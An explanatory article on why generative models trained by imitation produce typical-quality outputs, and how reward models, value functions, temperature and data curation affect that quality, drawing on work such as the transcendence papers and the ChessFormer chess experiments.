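# Why generative models produce typical outputs, and how reward models, value functions and data curation raise their quality

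## What does a generative model learn, and what would make one output better than another?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data, such as text, images, audio or video, resembling the data it learned from. Chatbots and image generators are familiar examples. The encyclopedia entry *Generative Modeling* (Zhu and Isola, 2025) names two features that distinguish these models from other machine learning. First, their output is large and structured, such as an essay or a picture, whereas a spam filter returns a single label. Second, one instruction has many acceptable outputs. Countless photographs fit "a beach at sunset", and a good model should be able to produce the whole range of them.

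A generative model assigns probabilities to the range of possible outputs. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) until the model's probabilities come close to the training distribution, which is the probabilities with which different texts or images occur in the data. After training, the model produces outputs by sampling, which means drawing them at random, with likelier outputs drawn more often. Two runs on the same instruction therefore usually give different results.

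### Text one token at a time, pictures out of noise

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Writing is then a loop: compute the probabilities, draw one token at random according to them, add it to the text, and start again. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the identity that makes this enough. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

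$$p(y) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1)\,p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the three-token text has a probability of 0.09. So a model that predicts the next token also implicitly assigns probabilities to whole documents. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, on a very large body of text, with no later training on examples of good behaviour or on rewards.

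Most image generators use a different procedure, diffusion. Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, list the image generator Stable Diffusion, the video generator Sora and the protein model AlphaFold 3 among the systems that rely on it. In training, a program takes a real picture, mixes in a known amount of random static, and adjusts a neural network to predict the static from the mixture. Generation runs the other way and begins with pure static. ICLR Blogposts' *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* breaks each step into four parts:

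1. The network predicts the noise in the current picture.
2. Subtracting that noise, with the right scaling, gives a rough estimate of the finished picture.
3. A formula turns the estimate into the centre of a range of slightly cleaner pictures.
4. The program draws one picture at random from that range.

Many repetitions later, the static has become an image.

In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, a network predicts the direction in which to push a noisy picture. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains that the best possible prediction at each moment is an average over all the directions compatible with the noisy picture at that moment. Following these averages turns noise into the right mixture of finished pictures, not into an average picture. Suppose the training set held just two pictures, one all black and one all white, in equal numbers.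 At the start, when there is only static, both endings are equally possible and the best prediction points toward grey. But some static is by chance slightly lighter overall. As the process goes on, a lighter canvas fits the white picture better than the black one, so the prediction tilts toward white, which makes the canvas lighter still. Half the runs end in white, half in black and none in grey.

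### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Training needs a number for how badly the model's probabilities fit the data. For language models that number is the cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 1 costs nothing. A token with probability one half costs one bit (with logarithms to base 2), and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cross-entropy is the average penalty:

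$$L(q) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log q(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of $y$ in the training distribution and $q(y)$ is the model's probability for it.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. With $p$ first, the average runs over the data, so, as Baptista and colleagues point out, we can train on a collection of sample texts without knowing $p$ itself.

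*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data, which is the data's inherent unpredictability and which no model can remove. Because this entropy is constant, lowering the cross-entropy moves the model's distribution closer to the data's. If the model is flexible enough to represent the true next-token probabilities, cross-entropy is lowest when it reproduces them exactly.

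A made-up case shows what this rewards. Suppose that after the words "the dog wagged", 70% of the writers in the training data put "its" and 30% put "it's", which is a mistake. Four models assign different probabilities to the correct spelling:

| Model's probability for "its" | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.22 |
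| 99% | 2.00 | 1.12 |

The model that spells correctly nine times in ten scores worse than the model that matches the writers' error rate, and even worse than the model that chooses between spellings with equal probability. Neither formula measures correct spelling or any other kind of quality.

Diffusion models instead minimize the squared error in the predicted noise. The ICLR Blogposts derivation also obtains this objective from a KL divergence, between the true denoising steps and the network's.

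### Three things people call "the average"

In August 2024, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that a program writing a story from a short prompt has to fill in all the choices the user did not make. He wrote that one way is to take "an average of the choices that other writers have made", which he said makes the result about as dull as it could be. Many people describe generative models this way, but "average" can mean at least three different things.

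One kind of average is the arithmetic mean, the sum divided by the count. The pixel-by-pixel mean of a thousand portraits is a blur that looks like nobody. Text mostly has no such mean. In *Why AI isn’t going to make art*, a forum thread about Chiang's essay, one commenter objected that there is no letter halfway between "a" and "b". The model has to sample one or the other, and the rest of the text then follows from that choice. The same commenter found the output of base models not at all bland, often bizarre or funny, and blamed the blandness of chatbots on later training. The commenter is right about the mechanism.

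The mode, the single most likely item, can be unlike everything else in the distribution. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, yet it turns up only about once in 87 attempts. Any particular sequence with 16 heads and 4 tails is 256 times less likely than that, but there are 4,845 such sequences, and together they account for about 22% of attempts. The mode is therefore a poor guide to what 20 tosses usually look like. A long text is also a long run of draws, so the most probable text need not resemble the texts that people write.

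For some purposes, the best output is the mode, the single most likely answer. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a person who guesses heads on every toss will be right 80% of the time, while a person who guesses heads on a random 80% of tosses will be right only 68% of the time. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) distinguishes maximising accuracy, which requires putting all the probability on the most likely answer, from matching a distribution, which is what a model trained to match the data is meant to do.

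The third sense is an ordinary draw, one item picked at random according to the distribution's probabilities. InfoQ, a website for software developers, compares this to a crowd guessing what a cat weighs. The mean of many people's guesses tends to be good, but one person's guess may be far off. A language model with neutral sampling settings behaves like one person picked from the crowd rather than returning the crowd's mean.

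The claim that imitation produces typical outputs is about this third sense. It means that a draw from a well-fitted model is like a draw from the training data, so good and bad work come up about as often as they did there. It doesn't mean that a model blends its sources into a blur or always picks the most common phrase. This weaker form of Chiang's complaint still holds, since ordinary writing on the internet is not especially good.

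### Quality as a reward

Judging whether one output is better than another requires a measure of quality, which the training formulas lack. The standard measure is a reward function $r(x, y)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a finished output $y$ and returns a number for how good $y$ is as a response to $x$.

An example from the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training models with human feedback, shows why the definition should include the prompt and the purpose. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a line about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The first continuation is a reasonable guess at what might follow those words on a web page,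 but a user with a question would score the second much higher.

The score can come from several sources. For some tasks a program can check the result, by running computer code against tests or comparing a calculation with the known answer. For others a person has to rate the output, or say which of two outputs is better. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, which estimates the scores that human raters would give. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also lists hand-written formulas and other AI models as sources. In a standard test where a simulated figure learns to walk, the designers' formula adds points for staying up and moving forward and subtracts points for effort. All of these scores only approximate what people want, and some do so poorly.

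A reward usually applies to a whole output. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of machine translation, where common quality scores such as BLEU cannot be split into a penalty for each token, as cross-entropy can. A model can therefore improve on cross-entropy, its training measure, without improving equally on the score its users care about.

An essay exam can illustrate the remaining terms. The student's writing habits are the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each next word for any question and any half-written page. A language model seen as something that acts is a policy in the same sense, usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The examiner's mark for the finished essay is the reward. A tutor who has read many marked essays and can guess the mark before the examiner gives it acts as a reward model. The teacher who decides which old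 essays the class should read, leaving out the bad ones, is doing data curation, which means choosing, filtering or weighting the examples that a model learns from. Nearly all training data is curated to some extent before training begins. Commercial developers remove duplicates and harmful material from web data, as Baptista and colleagues note, so the training distribution already differs somewhat from the raw internet.

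The value function is the term most easily confused with reward. Suppose the tutor looks over the student's shoulder halfway through the exam. There is no essay to mark yet, but the tutor can estimate what mark this one will get, on average, if this student finishes it. That estimate is the value of the half-written page. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of an output,

$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid x, y_{1:t} \,\right]$$

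which is the average reward over all the ways the policy $\pi$ might complete the text, each counted by its probability. The more general definition in RLHF Book's *Definitions* also allows for rewards that arrive along the way. The superscript $\pi$ matters because value depends on who does the finishing. Hand the same half-page to a stronger student and its value rises, although not a word on it has changed. The reward for a finished essay doesn't depend on the writer at all.

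At the last word, the value equals the reward because nothing remains to average over. Before the first word, the value is the mean reward of everything the policy would write in answer to the prompt. This mean is a numerical measure of "typical quality", which is possible because rewards can be averaged even though essays cannot.

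## Why does imitation produce typical outputs and not the best ones?

If a model has learned its training distribution perfectly, the mean reward of its outputs equals the mean reward of the training data. To show this, we first find the model with the lowest possible cross-entropy, then calculate the mean reward of its outputs.

### What a perfect imitator earns

For any output $y$, the penalty $-\log q(y)$ is the sum of $-\log p(y)$ and $\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. Averaging over the training distribution gives

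$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

As the previous section noted, training can lower only the KL divergence, and that is never negative. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of a positive number $z$ is at most $z-1$, with equality only at $z=1$:

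$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\;\le\;\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right)\le 0$$

The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the data, and only $q=p$ reaches it.

This result concerns whole texts, but it also applies to language models, which learn one token at a time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that the KL divergence between whole-text distributions is the sum of the next-token divergences, each weighted by how often its context occurs in the data. A model that matches every next-token distribution therefore also matches the distribution over whole texts. Sampling token by token gives an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts.

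The reward calculation takes one line. For a model that has reached $q=p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

and the right-hand side is the average reward of the data for that prompt. This is true of any reward function, because the reward played no part in training. In Aboulalaâ's words, high probability means "typical, not correct".

### Three answers to one prompt

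Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, and that people have given them in these proportions:

| Answer | Score | Probability in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 2 | 0.3 |

The perfect imitator's mean score is $0.1\times 9+0.6\times 5+0.3\times 2=4.5$. A user who asks once has a 10% chance of getting the excellent answer and a 30% chance of getting the poor one.

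Two other models show how little the training loss has to do with the score:

| Model | Excellent | Ordinary | Poor | Mean score | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.5 | 1.30 |
| Slightly worse writer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.35 |
| Much better writer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 8.05 | 2.97 |

The worse writer's loss is very close to the lowest possible and far below the better writer's. Training the better writer on this data would lower its mean score from 8.05 towards 4.5.

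### Can an imitator beat the people it learned from?

The data behind those proportions may come from several people of different ability. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model trained on such a mixture can outperform everyone who contributed to it. They call the contributors experts, whatever their skill. In their setting there are $k$ experts, and expert $i$ answers prompt $x$ according to a distribution $f_i(y\mid x)$. For each prompt, one expert chosen uniformly at random supplies the answer, so the training distribution is the plain average

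$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

The model has unlimited data and can represent any function, so minimising cross-entropy makes it equal to $\bar f$. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. At least one expert therefore always does as well as the model or better (their Proposition 1).

Suppose two people each wrote half the answers in the example. The careful writer's answers are excellent 20% of the time, ordinary 70% and poor 10%, for a mean of 5.5. The hasty writer's are ordinary half the time and poor half the time, for a mean of 3.5. Together they produce the table's mix of 10% excellent, 60% ordinary and 30% poor answers. The imitator's mean of 4.5 is higher than the hasty writer's but lower than the careful writer's.

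The proposition applies to sampling from the learned distribution without modifying it. In the same paper, chess models surpassed every player in their training data, but only when the researchers made move selection less random.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on invented facts. They took a network of real-world facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had the rest wrong. They then trained the small language model GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With neutral sampling settings, its accuracy stayed close to the share of facts each expert knew, as Proposition 1 predicts.

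The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt. Lawyers write more about law than gardeners do. Suppose that half the questions concern law and half concern gardening, and that a lawyer and a gardener each score 9 in their own field and 3 in the other, so each averages 6 overall. If both answer everything equally often, the imitator also averages 6. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, the imitator averages $0.9\times 9+0.1\times 3=8.4$ in both fields, which is higher than either expert's overall average, without any change to the sampling. Zhang and colleagues noted that unequal weights might let an imitator outperform the experts, but left the analysis to later work.

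Abreu and colleagues supplied a condition for two experts $a$ and $b$. Write $r_x(f_a)$ for expert $a$'s expected reward on prompt $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ for the share of the answers to $x$ that $a$ writes. The model can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

For the model to beat the best expert, people must tend to write more about what they know better. This isn't always enough. If one expert is better on every topic and also writes more, the condition is met, but the model still can't beat that expert. In the experiments, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the trained model answered almost perfectly. Those runs always took the model's most likely answer, so the results reflect both specialisation and less random sampling.

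Proposition 1 also assumes that the training data covers every prompt. Abreu and colleagues tested a model with about a billion parameters on questions that required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. A model can therefore combine what different experts knew, though much less reliably than it repeats what one of them wrote.

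### Does this make the prose "statistically average"?

Many people, including Ted Chiang in The New Yorker, have argued that generative models can only write average prose. *What Quality of Language Will LLMs Converge On?*, a professor's blog post from July 2023, made the case more carefully. It argued that producing the most likely text is a different aim from producing the best text, so better language models would come closer to the median writer and would not replace the top writers. A commenter in *Why AI isn’t going to make art* went further and described the output as the most likely version of a text.

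That last description is wrong because the imitator samples its answers and doesn't always give the most likely one. It gives that ordinary answer only 60% of the time. The blog post is right about the aim of training, but the quality of a typical answer is not an upper limit, since one answer in ten is as good as the best in the data.

A draw isn't a blend of writers either. When a model imitates a mixture of people, its next-token distribution is

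$$\bar f(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\sum_i w_i\, f_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad w_i\propto g(i\mid x)\,f_i(y_{<t}\mid x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $w_i$ is the probability that person $i$ is the one writing it. Each new token updates these weights. If the first sentence is in the hasty writer's manner, the weight moves to the hasty writer and the second sentence is likely to match. The resulting texts have exactly the distribution that would come from picking one writer at random and letting that writer finish. A perfect imitator of Hemingway and Henry James would sometimes write like one and sometimes like the other. It wouldn't write sentences of medium length.

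The same formula explains why the wording of a prompt matters. Suppose the user supplies an opening sentence that the careful writer is four times as likely to produce as the hasty one, and that gives no other information about the quality of the rest. The careful writer's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the hasty writer's falls to 0.2. The mean score rises from 4.5 to $0.8\times 5.5+0.2\times 3.5=5.1$, and the chance of an excellent answer rises from 10% to 16%. However strongly the opening favors the careful writer, the mean for this prompt cannot exceed that writer's 5.5. The opening must also come from outside the model to raise the overall mean. When the model generates its own opening, half the runs begin like the careful writer and half like the hasty one, so the mean over all runs is still 4.5.

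The forum post *LLMs and Literature* uses examples to show that how typical an output is depends on the prompt. It responds to an essay that called a chatbot's work on *Macbeth* a reflection of the mean and argued that extra instructions merely select a narrower mean, such as the average feminist essay. The post agrees that a request for an essay on the play's central themes will produce something close to the average of thousands of such essays. But no comparable set of examples exists for a story about a sentient vacuum cleaner, written as a cross between Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H. P. Lovecraft, and the result of that request was odd and florid.

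One commenter there replied that, in their experience, an ingenious prompt keeps a chatbot interesting only for a passage a few times as long as the prompt, after which the writing becomes predictable. The commenter then asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a fantasy romance and judged the result better than most amateur fan fiction. But the love interest was a scholar with "ink-stained fingers", a detail that had turned up regularly when the commenter gave other models similar requests. This is one reader's impression, but it fits the theory that when the prompt leaves a choice open, the model picks something common.

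Chatbots are weak evidence about imitation, however, because they are trained further after learning to imitate. The blog post's examples came from ChatGPT, and a commenter pointed out that ChatGPT swears at people far less often than a model trained on Reddit would if it merely matched its data. The popular argument holds only as a claim about frequency. Given an unspecific prompt, a good imitator will usually produce something ordinary, because the people it imitates usually did.

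### Where averaging really does blur

Some models do return an average, because they are trained to make a single prediction that minimises squared error. In the earlier training set of one black and one white picture, with black as 0 and white as 1, a guess of either 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5 per pixel. Mid-grey, at 0.5, has the lowest expected error, 0.25, even though no grey picture occurs in the data.

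*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) describes the problem in general form. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to lie near $+a$ or $-a$, with spread $\sigma$ around each. A prediction of 0, halfway between them, has the lowest expected squared error. But if $a$ is five times $\sigma$, the probability density at 0 is less than a hundred-thousandth of the density at either peak.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) added noise to pictures made of 100 small tiles, each a handwritten digit or a blank, and computed the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error. This reconstruction is the average of every picture that could lie behind the noise, weighted by likelihood, and it was blurry although the originals had crisp edges. Deblurring software has the same difficulty, since many sharp photographs could have produced the same blurred one. *Deblurring via Stochastic Refinement*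 (2021) avoids this by drawing one of the plausible sharp photographs at random instead of predicting their average.

A model trained on squared error produces a blurry image when it outputs a single averaged prediction as the final result. Diffusion models also train on squared error, but they avoid the blur by using each averaged prediction only to adjust the image slightly.

### Why an imperfect imitator can fall below the average

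The argument so far assumed a perfect imitator. Real models have limited parameters and data, so the direction of the KL divergence matters. Training minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ is the model's. Each term $p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is weighted by $p(y)$. If an output occurs in the data, its term grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. If an output never occurs in the data, its term is zero, and the only penalty for giving it probability is that less remains for everything else.

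A fourth possible answer in the example could be nonsense, which scores 0 and never appears in the data. A model that gives nonsense 10% of its probability and keeps the other answers in the same proportions as the data has a KL divergence of 0.15 bits. If a model avoids nonsense but cuts the excellent answer from 10% to 0.1%, the divergence is 0.53 bits, and if it drops the excellent answer altogether, the divergence is infinite. Training therefore favors the model that produces nonsense, although its mean score is only 4.05. Reversing the divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the model first, would favor the model that avoids nonsense. This divergence is infinite for a model that gives nonsense any probability, but only 0.74 bits for one that always gives the ordinary answer.

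*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) applies this to language models. A model could safely assign zero probability only if it had learned exactly which words can never follow a given context, and language is too complicated for that. Developers also often train on each text only once, so every update uses text that is new to the model. The safest course is therefore to leave a little probability on unexpected words in every context.

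Even a large share of bad outputs can barely worsen the training loss. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a hypothetical image generator that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs pure noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, is at most $\ln 100\approx 4.61$ nats per picture lower than the excellent model's (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Real models can differ by thousands of nats on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody would build such a generator, but stray pictures from diffusion models are a milder case of the same problem.

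In text, small errors also build up. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token text then has about a one in four million chance of containing none. Once such a token appears, it becomes part of the context for everything after it. Training doesn't prepare the model for such contexts, because the contexts used in training always come from real text.

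Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this drift in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared the models' uncertainty about the next token while writing with their average penalty on human text, which should match. The penalty stayed level or fell slightly as the human text went on, but the uncertainty kept rising as the models wrote. Earlier research had linked such a rise to more errors and less coherence. A base model's long texts can therefore be worse than typical human ones even when its next-token predictions are very good.

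*Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) argued that the conflict between covering all the data and producing good samples arises when the model is too small, and that a larger model could do both. Cao and colleagues found that larger models improved only slowly on prose. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the gap shrank so slowly as models grew that reducing it tenfold would take roughly ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank noticeably faster on computer code.

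They explain the drift with a simplified model in which writing a token that appeared only once in training throws the text off course. If the frequency of the token ranked $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of writing such a token falls with the number of training examples $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. In the code they studied, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so a thousand times more data cuts the chance tenfold. In prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely lowers the chance, because it brings in new rare tokens almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. The usual remedies, less random sampling and further training on instructions, reduce the drift but also reduce variety. Cao and colleagues proved that the drift can in principle be corrected without losing variety, if another model could predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be,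 but their procedure takes too much computation to use.

The pressure to cover everything in the data also has a benefit, since it keeps the excellent answers within reach. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

which is the share of the data that the model produces at most $1/N$ times as often as it should. Lower is better. A model that gives the excellent answer 0.1% of the time instead of 10% makes it a hundred times too rare, and a user would need about a thousand draws to see it once, where ten should do. Chen and colleagues proved that training on next tokens tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy does. The two can also part ways. In their experiments on a reasoning task with graphs, the KL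 divergence went on falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was then a poorer source of rare correct answers than an earlier one.

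## Does less random sampling bring out better outputs?

Everything so far has assumed that a program draws from the model's probabilities exactly as training left them. In practice, most programs that generate text first tilt the odds towards the likelier tokens. The usual control for this is the temperature, $T$:

$$q_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} q(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

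The program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, then divides by the total over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary so that the results again add up to 1. A temperature of 1, the neutral setting in the earlier sections, leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, and at 0.25 it becomes sixteen times as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

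Part of the benefit comes from suppressing the model's mistakes. Suppose, as in the previous section, that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. If that 3% is spread evenly over 300 tokens and ten plausible tokens share the other 97% equally, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 cuts the implausible share to about 0.55%. The chance that a 500-token text avoids all implausible tokens then rises from one in four million to about one in sixteen.

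Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95 on real base models and found that the setting that cancelled the drift in long texts was similar for small and large models. Lowering the temperature also raised the penalty on human text, which means the models covered less of what people write.

### Low temperature as a vote

Lower temperatures can also remove human mistakes from a model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model trained to imitate experts cannot outperform the best of them at temperature 1 (Proposition 1), but that it can when the temperature is low enough.

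If each expert has one fixed answer to a question, the model's probability for an answer is the share of experts who give it. Greedy decoding picks the most likely answer, so it returns the one with the most votes. An expert who varies between answers splits their vote among them. Zhang and colleagues proved that if greedy decoding scores higher on average than the best expert, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

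Two hypothetical chess players each find the right move 40% of the time. When they miss it, the first always makes one blunder and the second always makes a different one. Averaged over both players, the right move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 30%. Greedy decoding from this average always picks the right move, even though each player misses it more often than not.

Less random sampling can help even when a model learns from a single player, if that player knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one instead, because random mistakes rarely favor the same wrong move. It can also help when most players don't know the right move. Suppose that ten specialists each play perfectly in their own kind of position and guess at random in all others, and that a position has 20 legal moves. If each specialist gets an equal vote, the right move gets one full vote in ten plus a twentieth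 of the other nine, or 14.5%, while each wrong move gets 4.5%. The right move wins even though only one specialist knows it, because the other nine don't agree on an alternative.

### ChessFormer

To test the theory, the same researchers trained three 50-million-parameter networks, each called ChessFormer, to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The games came from a database of about a billion played on the site Lichess from January to October 2023. The researchers capped the players' ratings at 1000 for the first network, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

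Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at levels rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A network that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, which put the network capped at 1000 several hundred points above the strongest players in its training data. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

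The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. Over 100 games by the 1000 network, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. In one position, the queen could capture a rook or a bishop but would be lost on the next move. As the temperature fell, the probability shifted to a safer capture of a pawn. The lower temperature mainly reduced blunders and didn't make the network a strong player, since it still chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature 1.

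Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its data was less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random slips. To check, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, and found that variety fell as the cap rose. However, most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measurement mainly covers openings. Three networks is also a small sample, and the result would look much the same if 1500 were near the limit for a network of this size playing without a board.

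Lower temperatures also improved the scores of language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. But the researchers describe their findings as "just denoising of errors" and not as evidence that a model can produce ideas beyond those of human experts.

### What a vote cannot find

The vote works best when errors are independent. In the invented-facts experiments, Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts. With greedy decoding, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The simulation drew each expert's errors separately, so on a typical question about 20 experts have the right answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones.

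Abreu and colleagues point out that real people share misconceptions. If 30 of the 80 held the same false belief, it would win the vote by 30 to 20. Greedy decoding would then repeat the false belief every time, while the neutral setting would still give the right answer one time in five.

Quality that is rare has the same problem as truth that is unpopular. In the earlier example with three possible answers, if each counts as a single token, temperature changes the mix as follows:

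| Temperature | Excellent (9) | Ordinary (5) | Poor (2) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.50 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 67% | 27% | 4.45 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 78% | 20% | 4.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 4.83 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.00 |

Lowering the temperature eventually raises the mean from 4.5 to 5 because the poor answer disappears. The excellent answer disappears too, and it becomes rare faster. It is a third as likely as the poor answer at a temperature of 1 but only a ninth as likely at 0.5, so a small reduction in temperature lowers the mean slightly. A user willing to ask thirty times and keep the best result would do much better at a temperature of 1.

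For a single choice like this one, calculus gives a general rule:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/T)}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\log q\big)$$

Here the mean and the covariance are both taken under the current distribution $q_T$. Lowering the temperature raises the mean score as long as likelier answers tend to be better. In chess that is often true, partly because a position may have one best move, and everyone who finds it writes the same few characters. Good essays differ from one another, so probability is spread across many of them, just as it is across errors.

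### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested whether likelier text is better by asking 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts with a wide range of likelihoods under GPT-2. The average rating rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. The researchers named this drop the likelihood trap.

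In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued the opening of an article about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 was sensible, but one at −14 just repeated the opening. This repetition is like the coin landing heads 20 times in a row. A continuation of a different text, at −229, was a string of garbled names. Overall, less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability lay beyond the turning point, although for some prompts nearly half of the samples did.

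The same study compared sampling methods using more than 38,000 paired ratings. One method was nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. The neutral setting produced the most varied text and received the lowest ratings. The usual methods all improved ratings by reducing variety. At the same level of variety, they performed about equally well, except that nucleus sampling did best when variety was low.

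All of these methods adjust probabilities one token at a time, which is different from making likely whole texts more likely. Suppose that a text can begin with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. The two possible texts that begin with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that begin with B have 0.25 each. A temperature of 0.5 applied at each token leaves A and B equally likely. Applied to whole texts, the same temperature squares the four probabilities and rescales them, which gives A about 58% because the most likely text begins with A. The 2020 study tested this whole-text version, discarding anything beyond the turning point, and raters liked it less than any of the token-by-token methods. A later section covers power sampling, which also sharpens the probabilities of whole texts.

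### How much information good text carries

Two years later, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offered an explanation for the turning point. They measure the information in a text as $-\log q(y)$, so surprising texts carry more than predictable ones. The average over the model's distribution is the entropy. They propose that people find a text human-like when its information is close to this average. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. Machine translation provides an extreme example of too little information, because a translation model's most likely output is often an empty string.

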